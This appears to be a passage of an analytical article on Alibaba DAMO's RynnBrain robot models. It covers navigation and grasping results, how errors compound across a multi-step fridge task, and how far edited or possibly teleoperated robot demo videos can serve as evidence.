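| Carry it | The carton slips | The gap between the fingers changes | Put it down and grip it again |
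| Put it down | The fingers open too early or too near an edge | The carton moves after release | Push it back from the edge |
| Close the door | The door swings open again | A gap remains beside the frame | Push again, or move whatever is in the way |

A camera could detect most of these failures. A robot can try again after some of them, such as a stuck door, but it can't undo others, such as a burst milk carton.

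Developers have begun to measure how well models notice such things. In April 2026 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had improved at success detection, judging from images whether a robot has completed its task. For the next version, Google reported results on "moment finding", picking out when something happens in a video, such as when a cup is full enough to stop pouring. The model was 91.3 per cent accurate, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size matters little when a robot has to notice that a fridge door has stayed shut, but a great deal when it drops a carton, which falls a metre in 0.45 seconds.

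Dang and colleagues describe no separate check of this kind for RynnBrain-Plan, which has only the next camera image to go by.

### Stopping within reach

DAMO's evidence on the first two steps comes from RynnBrain-Nav, the version that follows directions. Dang and colleagues tested it on R2R-CE, a benchmark set in photorealistic simulations of real buildings. The model must follow written directions, such as to pass the couches and wait near a round table, through rooms that were not in its training data. By the benchmark's usual rule, a run succeeds if the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal.

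| Measure on R2R-CE | RynnBrain-Nav-8B | StreamVLN |
|---|---|---|
| Came close enough to the goal at some point | 71.6% | 64.2% |
| Stopped close enough to the goal | 58.6% | 56.9% |
| Success weighted by path length | 49.6 | 51.9 |
| Average distance from the goal at the end | 4.92 m | 4.98 m |

DAMO formatted its training data using a method from StreamVLN, an earlier navigation model. RynnBrain-Nav came close to the goal more often than StreamVLN, but in 13 per cent of all runs it came close and then ended up somewhere else, compared with about 7 per cent for StreamVLN. Dang and colleagues conclude that their model is good at getting to the right area but imprecise in where it finally stops.

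Detours may explain part of the gap, since a robot that wanders passes more places. Success weighted by path length, or SPL, penalises detours:

SPL = 100 × (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

For each of the N runs, S is 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it failed, l is the length of the shortest route, and p is the distance the robot travelled. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs, which is 85 per cent for RynnBrain-Nav and 91 per cent for StreamVLN.

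RynnBrain-Nav improved by training on its own mistakes. After the first round of fine-tuning, DAMO let the model steer, collected the routes it took and added them to the training data. One round of this raised its success rate from 50.6 to 56.4 per cent, a second raised it to 58.5 per cent, and a third added little.

A successful run could still leave the robot 3 metres from the milk carton, too far to reach it, and RynnBrain-Nav's movements are too coarse to close that gap precisely. The model can only move the robot forward by 30 cm or turn it by 15 degrees, so even the nearest available stopping point may be 15 cm too near or too far, and the robot may face 7.5 degrees to one side. At that angle, a point 70 cm ahead of the robot is off by about 9 cm.

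A fridge leaves less room than that. Suppose the door is 60 cm wide, the arm reaches 80 cm, and the carton is 20 cm behind the front of the fridge, at shoulder height. If the robot faces the middle of the fridge, its shoulder can be at most 60 cm from the front. As the door opens, its edge crosses the robot's centre line at a distance of

√(60² − 30²) ≈ 52 cm

That leaves 8 cm for the parts of the robot in front of its shoulder. A robot with a deeper body would have to stand to one side, or back away while opening the door and then move in again, which would require two accurate stops.

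A developer could use RynnBrain-Nav to get the robot to the kitchen and another method for the last metre. For example, the software could measure the distance to the fridge handle with a depth camera and move the base a few centimetres at a time. DAMO has not reported testing such an adjustment.

Dang and colleagues also show picture sequences of RynnBrain-Nav in a real building. In one, the instruction is to go past a whiteboard and stop at a red fire hydrant. They give no success rate for these runs. Alibaba DAMO Academy's project page lists its navigation videos and its "Real-Robot Demos" under separate headings.

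### Pulling against the seal

A magnetic seal holds most fridge doors shut, so the robot has to pull hardest at the start. The resistance then drops suddenly, and an arm still pulling at full strength may throw the door open and shake the bottles on its shelves.

The force needed also depends on where the robot pulls, because the turning effect on the door is the force multiplied by the distance from the hinge. A door that takes 30 N to open at a handle 55 cm from the hinge takes 60 N at half that distance.

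Pinching the handle may not work. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, pulling with 30 N would require each of two fingers to press with 30 N, which is 15 times the force that held the dry orange in the earlier example. Hooking the fingers behind the handle avoids this because the handle then pushes directly against them.

After the seal gives way, the handle moves along an arc. If the arm pulls the handle 20 cm straight out, the door has turned by an angle θ, where

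sin θ = 20 / 55, so θ ≈ 21°

and the handle has moved sideways by

55 × (1 − cos θ) ≈ 3.8 cm

An arm controlled to follow a straight line would push against the hinge. With a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre, an error of 3.8 cm produces a sideways force of about 38 N. Impedance control can lower the stiffness to 200 N per metre, which cuts the force to less than 8 N.

RynnBrain learned something about doors in its general training. Dang and colleagues' examples include requests to open a yellow cabinet door and to close a bathroom door, which the model answers by drawing a path on the picture. The path could show a controller which way to pull, but it gives no information about force, and these examples involve no robot.

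### How errors compound

The chance of completing a chain of independent steps is the product of the chances of completing each one. In DAMO's arm trials, RynnBrain-VLA lifted the right object 77 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of four successful picks in a row is

0.77⁴ ≈ 0.35

The confidence interval for one pick, 59 to 88 per cent, becomes 12 to 60 per cent for four.

If each of the eight steps in the fridge task were as unreliable as one of those picks, the robot would complete the task about 12 per cent of the time. To complete it 90 per cent of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step 98.7 per cent of the time.

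Retries raise these figures a great deal. If a robot can try each pick up to r more times, the chance of success for that pick is

1 − (1 − p)^(r+1)

If each attempt at a pick has a 0.77 probability of success, allowing one retry per pick raises the chance of success to 95 per cent for a single pick and 80 per cent for all four. Allowing two retries per pick raises the four-pick figure to 95 per cent.

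This assumes that the robot notices every failure and that nothing has changed when it tries again. In DAMO's trials, six of RynnBrain-VLA's seven failures were empty grips, which a robot could detect from a camera image or the gap between its fingers. A slightly more realistic estimate allows one retry after each empty grip and none after a wrong object. The robot would then succeed at 92 per cent of picks and complete four in a row 72 per cent of the time.

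Failures can also be linked. For example, a badly placed camera would make every pick that day less likely to succeed. The table below compares three cases, each with an average success rate of 77 per cent per pick.

| How the picks are linked | Four in a row, no retries | Four in a row, one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 80% |
| 95% success on good days, 59% on equally common bad days | 47% | 73% |
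| All succeed or all fail | 77% | 77% |

Linked failures cluster in fewer attempts, so more attempts avoid them. But retries help less, because the cause of the first failure often remains. If a carton is too wide for the gripper, a second try will also fail.

In the fridge task, a step can also succeed in a way that makes the next one harder. Suppose the robot opens the door in 90 per cent of attempts, but a third of those times it opens only halfway. It then gets the carton out 90 per cent of the time with the door fully open and 50 per cent of the time with it half open. The chance of completing both steps is

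0.9 × (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.5) = 0.69

It would be 0.81 if the door were always fully open. Scoring the door only as open or shut would hide the cause of the difference.

### The planner and the arm together

Dang and colleagues combine two models, with RynnBrain-Plan directing RynnBrain-VLA on a Franka arm. Their evidence for this system is a sequence of images from a multi-step task and a statement that the system performed robustly. They also compare it in words with Gemini directing π0.5, but give no success rate, task progress or number of attempts for either system.

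The separate tests of the two models can't fill this gap. A person carried out the planner's sub-tasks by hand and almost never failed, so the planner rarely had to deal with a dropped or missed object. With RynnBrain-VLA as the controller, about one pick in four would fail.

The design does make retries possible. After a missed grip, the next image still shows the orange on the table, and the planner can send the pick-up command again. However, the planner has to rely on that image over its record of past steps, and Dang and colleagues don't say whether any of the planner's 300 demonstrations included a failed grip. If none did, the planner may have had little training in recovering from one.

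### The July trials on three robots

The best published figures for RynnBrain on multi-step tasks come from the trials of RynnBrain 1.1. Li and colleagues ran three main tasks, with 20 attempts at each:

- Sprinkling petals, on the two-armed Astribot S1. The robot has to watch the container and continue only when it is empty.
- Pouring wine, also on the Astribot S1. The robot has to line the bottle up with the glass and control the pour.
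- Grabbing spatulas, on the Tianji-Wuji, which has two arms and two dexterous hands with 20 joints each.

The table gives the number of successful attempts, with the process score in brackets.

| Controller | Petals, 4 sub-tasks | Wine, 5 sub-tasks | Spatulas, 3 sub-tasks | Successes out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-VLA, trained on all tasks together | 17 (88.75) | 19 (97) | 19 (96.67) | 55 |
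| RynnBrain-VLA, trained on one task at a time | 17 (87.5) | 16 (88) | 19 (98.33) | 52 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15 (86.25) | 13 (77) | 16 (86.67) | 44 |
| π0.5 | 12 (65) | 13 (69) | 14 (83.33) | 39 |
| Qwen-based VLA | 13 (75) | 13 (75) | 10 (55) | 36 |

These results are much better than February's, and the tasks were harder. The lead over Nvidia's GR00T is less certain than it looks. If GR00T and the version of RynnBrain-VLA trained on one task at a time were equally good, a gap of eight or more successes would still occur about 11 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also report that training on all tasks and robots together improved the results, but a gap of three or more successes would occur by chance more than half the time.

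The process scores show how far the failed attempts got. When trained on one task at a time, RynnBrain-VLA failed with the petals three times and missed 10 of the 12 sub-tasks in those attempts. It failed with the wine four times and missed 12 of the 20 sub-tasks. It therefore tended to fail early, so the steps that depended on the missed ones never happened.

If the sub-tasks were independent, an 80 per cent success rate over five of them would mean about 96 per cent for each, and an eight-step task would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. This estimate is optimistic for the fridge task because DAMO's staff had trained the controllers on recordings of the tasks the controllers performed. In the model card, Alibaba DAMO Academy claims "strong cross-platform generalization" across the three robots, but each robot needed its own teleoperated demonstrations.

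None of the tasks that Dang and colleagues or Li and colleagues describe in their text involves a robot opening a door. The closest task is pulling a chair, which Li and colleagues tested on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. RynnBrain-VLA succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts (90 per cent) and GR00T in 15 of 20 (75 per cent). Two equally good controllers would differ by that much about 40 per cent of the time.

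Opening a fridge is like pulling a chair in that the robot has to pull something heavy without losing its balance. But a fridge door has a seal that suddenly gives way, and its hinge forces the handle along one path, while a chair can slide in any direction.

The G1 is also the closest DAMO came to testing an arm on a moving base. RynnBrain-VLA sends codes for whole-body movement to a separate controller called SONIC, which turns them into joint positions, so the legs can move too. The Astribot S1 has wheels, according to *RynnVLA-Latent* (2026), which presents another model tested on it. But RynnBrain-VLA's 23 outputs for the Astribot control only its arms, grippers, head and torso, so the model sent no commands to the wheels when the robot changed its viewpoint during the tasks.

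The Astribot's hardware seems well suited to fetching milk. Each arm can carry 5 kg when stretched out and return to a position to within 0.1 mm, so a miss of several centimetres would almost certainly be caused by the software or by the base stopping in the wrong place.

Besides the chair, Li and colleagues' additional tests cover placing, flipping and delivering objects. Delivery is relevant to the carrying step, but the report's main comparisons all use the three tasks in the table.

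### Measured results from other systems

Other developers have tested some of the steps that DAMO's trials leave out. Google DeepMind (2026) released a VLA in July that controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips", along with a planner for tasks that last several minutes. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next VLA on 10 November.

The company tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives results for three of them:

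| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

The lid task is reasonably similar to closing a fridge door, although the lid has no seal. The cup task is somewhat like taking out the carton, since the robot has to free the cup from where it hangs before putting it down. If success on each task were independent, a robot with these success rates would complete both about 70 per cent of the time. The results also vary so widely that a score on one household task is little help in predicting the score on another.

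Google DeepMind's best-known result is from a factory trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik. An Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the trial took place on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, and had a success rate of 96 per cent. As in DAMO's joined system, one model tracked the overall job while another moved the arms and hands.

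According to 凤凰网科技, Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the line moved. It is also unclear what counts as one success. If the 96 per cent applies to a single bracket, a container of ten would be correct about 66 per cent of the time. If it applies to a full container of ten, the robot handled about 99.6 per cent of the brackets correctly.

Kitchens differ from one another, whereas a factory can keep its bins in the same place every day. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that in tests of real robots in unfamiliar environments, models with stronger general training did better without further adjustment. The Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model also set a record on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated kitchens, though its success rate was still only 57.6 per cent, compared with the previous best of 46.6.

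## What a robot video can prove

A clip of a robot putting fruit in a basket can look like evidence for a much larger claim: that RynnBrain lets robots do household work. Getting from the clip to that claim takes five premises:

1. The event happened as the video shows it.
2. No person steered the robot.
3. RynnBrain made the decisions.
4. The clip is typical of the robot's attempts.
5. The ability carries over to other objects and other rooms.

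The argument depends on all five premises, so doubts about them add up. A viewer who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, taking the earlier ones as given, should be only 59 per cent sure of all five (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The claim about household work could still be true if a premise were false, but the video would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

### Cuts and playback speed

DAMO had little reason to fake a fruit clip, because its own trials show it had a robot arm and software that could usually pick up the right object. Editing is a more likely problem, since companies routinely edit publicity videos.

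Suppose a clip shows a robot putting four pieces of fruit into a basket. At RynnBrain-VLA's measured success rate of 77 per cent per pick, the robot would manage four in a row in about 35 per cent of attempts. A crew filming without cuts would need about three takes on average to get a flawless clip. If the editor can cut after each piece of fruit, they can remove every missed grip, so almost any filming session will yield a flawless clip.

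Playback speed affects how much a successful demonstration proves. If the robot takes 80 seconds to move an orange, a clip at four times normal speed shows it doing so in 20. Industry research cited by PYMNTS found that robots in early deployments worked at less than half the efficiency of people, measured by speed, reliability and sustained output, which a short clip can't show at any playback speed.

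The original uncut recording, with a running clock in view, would settle both questions. DAMO could easily publish it if it kept the files.

### Who was steering

It can be hard to tell from a video whether a person is controlling a robot. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a 30-second clip of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt. According to Creative Bloq's *Elon's laundry robot has healed my tech existentialism*, viewers spotted a hand at the bottom right of the picture that seemed to be controlling the robot. Musk then said Optimus could not yet fold a shirt autonomously.

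Later that year, guests at a Tesla event met Optimus robots that served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors. People were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely, which Tesla had not advertised (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*). At least one robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human."

In a third case, in December 2025, an Optimus handing out water in Miami knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Some viewers thought the gesture looked like an operator taking off a virtual-reality headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that nobody outside Tesla knows what happened, and the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Musk has said that other Optimus performances, including a kung fu routine at a film premiere, ran on AI with nobody controlling the robot.

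A smooth success is weak evidence either way. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the robot was autonomous after someone has seen the video:

odds after = odds before × P(success | autonomous) / P(success | teleoperated)

Suppose a viewer is 75 per cent sure that the robot is autonomous, which is odds of 3 to 1. If an autonomous robot succeeds 77 per cent of the time and a skilled operator 95 per cent, seeing one success multiplies those odds by about 0.81, which should lower the viewer's confidence to 71 per cent. Some mistakes are better evidence of autonomy. If a robot closes its gripper on air beside an orange and then moves the empty gripper to the basket, probably no person is watching through its cameras.

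DAMO certainly has footage of teleoperated arms, because its staff made the training recordings for RynnBrain-VLA by teleoperation. Those recordings would look much the same as autonomous runs. In footage of the tests where a person carried out the plan with a handheld gripper, their hand would normally be visible.

Few companies label their videos clearly. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) covered ten videos from robot makers and checked nine of them on 28 October 2026. Three, all from the American company Figure, had a statement that the robot was autonomous. One from AgiBot had a partial label, and five had no statement. The Chinese company Unitree labeled a September post "Fully Autonomous" but left the label off the launch video for its next robot.

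A label is still only the company's word, though a specific false statement would be embarrassing if it came out. A visitor could check more directly by disconnecting the room from the network, since in DAMO's July trials the computer running the model sat beside the robot and connected straight to it. The visitor could also make sure nobody was holding a controller and ask for the fruit in a different order.

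### Dividing the credit

On DAMO's project page, Dang and colleagues write that RynnBrain's plans enable "downstream VLA models" to carry out tasks, but they don't name those models. A robot's success in a video could therefore come from RynnBrain's plans, the VLA, the recordings used for fine-tuning, the robot's hardware, or some combination.

Putting fruit in a basket is an especially poor test of a planner, because the robot can pick up the pieces in any order and the camera shows which ones are already in the basket. A single VLA trained to "put the fruit in the basket" might do it without a planner. Even the planners that DAMO trained without conversation history completed most of the easiest fruit-sorting test, which is harder than filling a basket.

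A tester has to change one part and keep the rest fixed to find out what that part contributes. DAMO did this for the controller. RynnBrain-VLA beat the matching Qwen-based controller in both February and July, so RynnBrain's general training probably helped. But the Qwen-based controller succeeded in 60 per cent of its attempts both times, thanks to its base model, the recordings and the robot.

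The comparison for the joined system is less useful. Dang and colleagues set RynnBrain-Plan and RynnBrain-VLA against Gemini and π0.5, so both the planner and the controller changed at once. Testing all four pairings would separate them. The results in this example are invented:

| Planner | Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Plan | RynnBrain-VLA | 80% |
| RynnBrain-Plan | π0.5 | 60% |
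| Gemini | RynnBrain-VLA | 50% |
| Gemini | π0.5 | 45% |

Switching the planner from Gemini to RynnBrain-Plan adds 15 points with π0.5 as the controller and 30 with RynnBrain-VLA. Switching the controller from π0.5 to RynnBrain-VLA adds 5 points with Gemini and 20 with RynnBrain-Plan. Averaging each pair credits the planner with 22.5 points and the controller with 12.5, which add up to the 35-point gap between the best and worst systems. Game theorists call this split the Shapley value. Each switch adds more here when the other has also been made, as it might in reality, because precise coordinates are more useful to a controller that has learned to use them.

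The effect of hardware is harder to isolate in DAMO's results. In July each robot did different tasks, so any difference in their results could equally come from the tasks. In the chair test on the Unitree G1, though, Li and colleagues ran both Nvidia's GR00T and RynnBrain-VLA with the same whole-body controller, SONIC.

### One success in one attempt

A clip of one success is compatible with almost any success rate. The usual way to express this is an exact 95 per cent confidence interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval. When all n attempts succeed, its lower end is the success rate p that solves

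pⁿ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

The 0.025 is half of the 5 per cent that the interval leaves out. The upper end is 100 per cent because there were no failures.

| Successes in a row | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 47.8% |
| 10 | 69.2% |
| 50 | 92.9% |
| 282 | 98.7% |

The bound for one attempt is 2.5 per cent because a robot that succeeds only one time in 40 would have a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding on that attempt. The row for five successes applies to the 8B RynnBrain-Plan, which completed the easiest fruit-sorting instruction perfectly five times. Fetching milk takes eight steps, and the last row shows what it would take to demonstrate that each step is reliable enough for a robot to succeed at the whole task nine times out of ten.

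A clip with several pieces of fruit gives more information about single picks. If the picks were independent, four successful picks in one uncut take would put the lower bound on the success rate at about 40 per cent per pick.

All of these figures assume that nobody chose the attempts for their results. A publicity team normally does choose. If a robot makes k attempts, the chance of getting at least one success to publish is

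1 − (1 − p)^k

If a robot succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 92 per cent. If a viewer knew that DAMO had filmed 20 attempts and published one success, but knew nothing about the other 19, the lower bound on the success rate could be no higher than 0.13 per cent. If the number of attempts is unknown, the clip shows only that the success rate is above zero.

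Tesla's 2016 video of a car driving itself is a documented case of a company choosing which run to show. Tesla's director of Autopilot software later testified in a lawsuit that drivers had taken over during test runs and that a car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. The published video showed a trip without those problems.

Public failures are also small samples. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's H2-X humanoid lost part of a leg after failing a side flip at an event in Hangzhou in October. A day earlier, Unitree had released a video of the H2-X jumping from a platform about 4 metres high and then flipping. The fall doesn't show that the video was fake. Even if the two stunts had been the same, one success in two attempts would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 98.7 per cent for the success rate.

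DAMO's counted trials are therefore the best reason to think that RynnBrain's robots succeed fairly often. RynnBrain-VLA succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts, which is much stronger evidence than a flawless clip of fruit sorting would be, even though the trials used bread and bowls instead of fruit.

### Other fruit and other kitchens

Some evidence suggests that RynnBrain can handle unfamiliar situations. The larger RynnBrain-Plan cleared a table without having seen demonstrations of that task, and RynnBrain-Nav followed directions through simulated buildings not in its training data. The basic models have also learned from millions of pictures of ordinary rooms and objects, so they should have little difficulty recognising an unfamiliar kind of pear.

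Movement is the weak point, because the February version of RynnBrain-VLA learned from recordings of only three objects. It might recognise a bunch of grapes but have no suitable way to pick it up.

More attempts in the same kitchen do little to answer this question, because they share the same lighting, table and camera position. If ρ is the correlation between attempts in one kitchen, n attempts spread evenly over several kitchens, with m in each, are worth about

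n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. With an illustrative ρ of 0.2, 50 attempts come out as follows:

| Kitchens | Attempts in each | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

A robot could put fruit in a basket 50 times in a row in DAMO's laboratory and still leave much doubt about how well it would do in a home. In a convincing test, people outside DAMO would choose the kitchens and the fruit after the model had been trained. DAMO would also need to publish a list of the objects and rooms in its recordings, so others could tell which ones in the test were new.

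### What outsiders can repeat

A released model lets other people check some of a company's claims without relying on its videos. Dang and colleagues write that they released all their code, benchmarks and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify the models, including commercially.

The model card for Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain-8B* lists eight released models: four basic models, two sizes of RynnBrain-Plan, and one each of RynnBrain-CoP and RynnBrain-Nav. One of the basic models, with 4 billion parameters, is not in the technical report. Leaving it out gives seven, which matches the count in the launch coverage and confirms that RynnBrain-Plan was the specialised model that came in two sizes.

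RynnBrain-VLA is not on the list. The July list on Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain1.1-2B* page also omits it and includes only the three basic models of version 1.1, even though the same page promotes RynnBrain-VLA's results on real robots. The teleoperated recordings also appear to be unpublished. DAMO's February release statement did not mention training data, and the Hugging Face page for the July report by Li and colleagues links to no datasets.

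This leaves outsiders able to repeat some parts of the work but not others:

| Claim to check | What DAMO has released | What an outsider must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Basic models, benchmark, code | A suitable computer |
| Plans for sorting fruit | RynnBrain-Plan | Fruit, a camera, and a person to move things |
| Picking up objects | Basic 2B model and a training recipe | A robot arm and new recordings |
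| The February clips | No controller or recordings | Most of the physical system |

Outside researchers have reported benchmark scores for RynnBrain. *EmbodiedMind* gives a RefSpatial-Bench score close to DAMO's own, which supports DAMO's claims about what its model can locate in a picture.

The planning tests would be the cheapest physical experiment to repeat because a laboratory would not need a robot. The technical report gives the instructions, and a person can move the fruit by hand. The laboratory could run each instruction 20 times instead of five and publish every result.

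Repeating the arm trials would take more work. A laboratory could fine-tune the 2-billion-parameter RynnBrain with DAMO's published settings, but it would have to record its own training data by teleoperating its own arm. If the results were poor, the cause could be the recordings, the arm or the model. Good results would show that DAMO's method works elsewhere, but not that the robots in the February clips used it.

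No outside laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the fruit, plate or milk tasks, the planning tests, or the trials with RynnBrain-VLA. The model card for the 8-billion-parameter version showed 2,098 downloads in a month, though.

### Fairer robot tests

DAMO already follows some good practices. Its researchers varied the objects' starting positions in both the February and July arm trials. In July they also used a fixed definition of success for each task and let each model use the movement chunk length that suited it best: 32 steps for RynnBrain-VLA, 40 for GR00T and 50 for π0.5. Using RynnBrain's setting for all three could have made the other models look worse than they are.

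DAMO doesn't describe any blinding. A tester who knows which model is running may place an orange a little more conveniently for the model they prefer, or stop another model's attempt a little sooner. In a blind test, a computer picks the model at random and hides its name until someone has recorded the result. The tester puts the objects back in the same positions for each model, often by lining them up with a photograph.

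Blind testing also works across laboratories. In RoboArena, a network of university laboratories that use the same type of robot arm, evaluators choose their own task and scene, run two models without knowing which is which, and record which did better. Because the tasks and scenes vary, a developer can't tune a model to one familiar setup.

A common way to combine such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each robot model a strength s and sets

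P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75 per cent of their comparisons. The model can rank two systems that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same systems. However, it measures only which system is better. The better system may still drop half the fruit, so a report also needs to include success rates.

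Fair tests also need enough attempts. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts with each system. If the true rates were the 77 and 60 per cent that DAMO measured in February for RynnBrain-VLA and the Qwen-based controller, n would be about 113. DAMO ran 30.

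The tester should choose the number of attempts in advance, because stopping as soon as their own model is ahead inflates its apparent lead. The published results should include every attempt, the reason for each failure, the time taken, and any moment when a person stepped in.

A video's caption can give a short version of the same record. An honest caption for a fruit clip might read, "This is one take at normal speed, with no human control. The robot ran RynnBrain-Plan-8B with RynnBrain-VLA. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, and this is attempt 6." The numbers are invented, but a caption like this would answer most questions about editing, human control, which models were used and how the clip was chosen. A link to all 20 recordings would let viewers check it.

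### Why demonstrations are still worth making

Companies make demonstrations partly because proper tests take longer. Comparing two controllers over 113 attempts each, at three minutes per attempt, takes more than 11 hours of robot time, not counting time to reset the table. A clip can take an afternoon, so a small laboratory can show an idea early and find out whether it is worth testing properly.

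Videos also show details that scores omit. In DAMO's February arm trials, a lift that crushed the bread could count as a success, but a viewer would see the damage. Video can also show a robot hesitating for ten seconds before each orange or dragging its cables through a finished row. Video of the Optimus fall in Miami drew attention to the possibility of hidden operators, which a table of success rates would not have done.

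A single uncut, autonomous success proves that a robot can do a task, whatever the success rate. Such proof matters little for putting an orange in a basket, since other groups had already built grippers that pick up apples and oranges. It would matter more for the milk clip if the fridge door was shut at the start, because none of the tasks DAMO describes in its reports has a robot opening a door.
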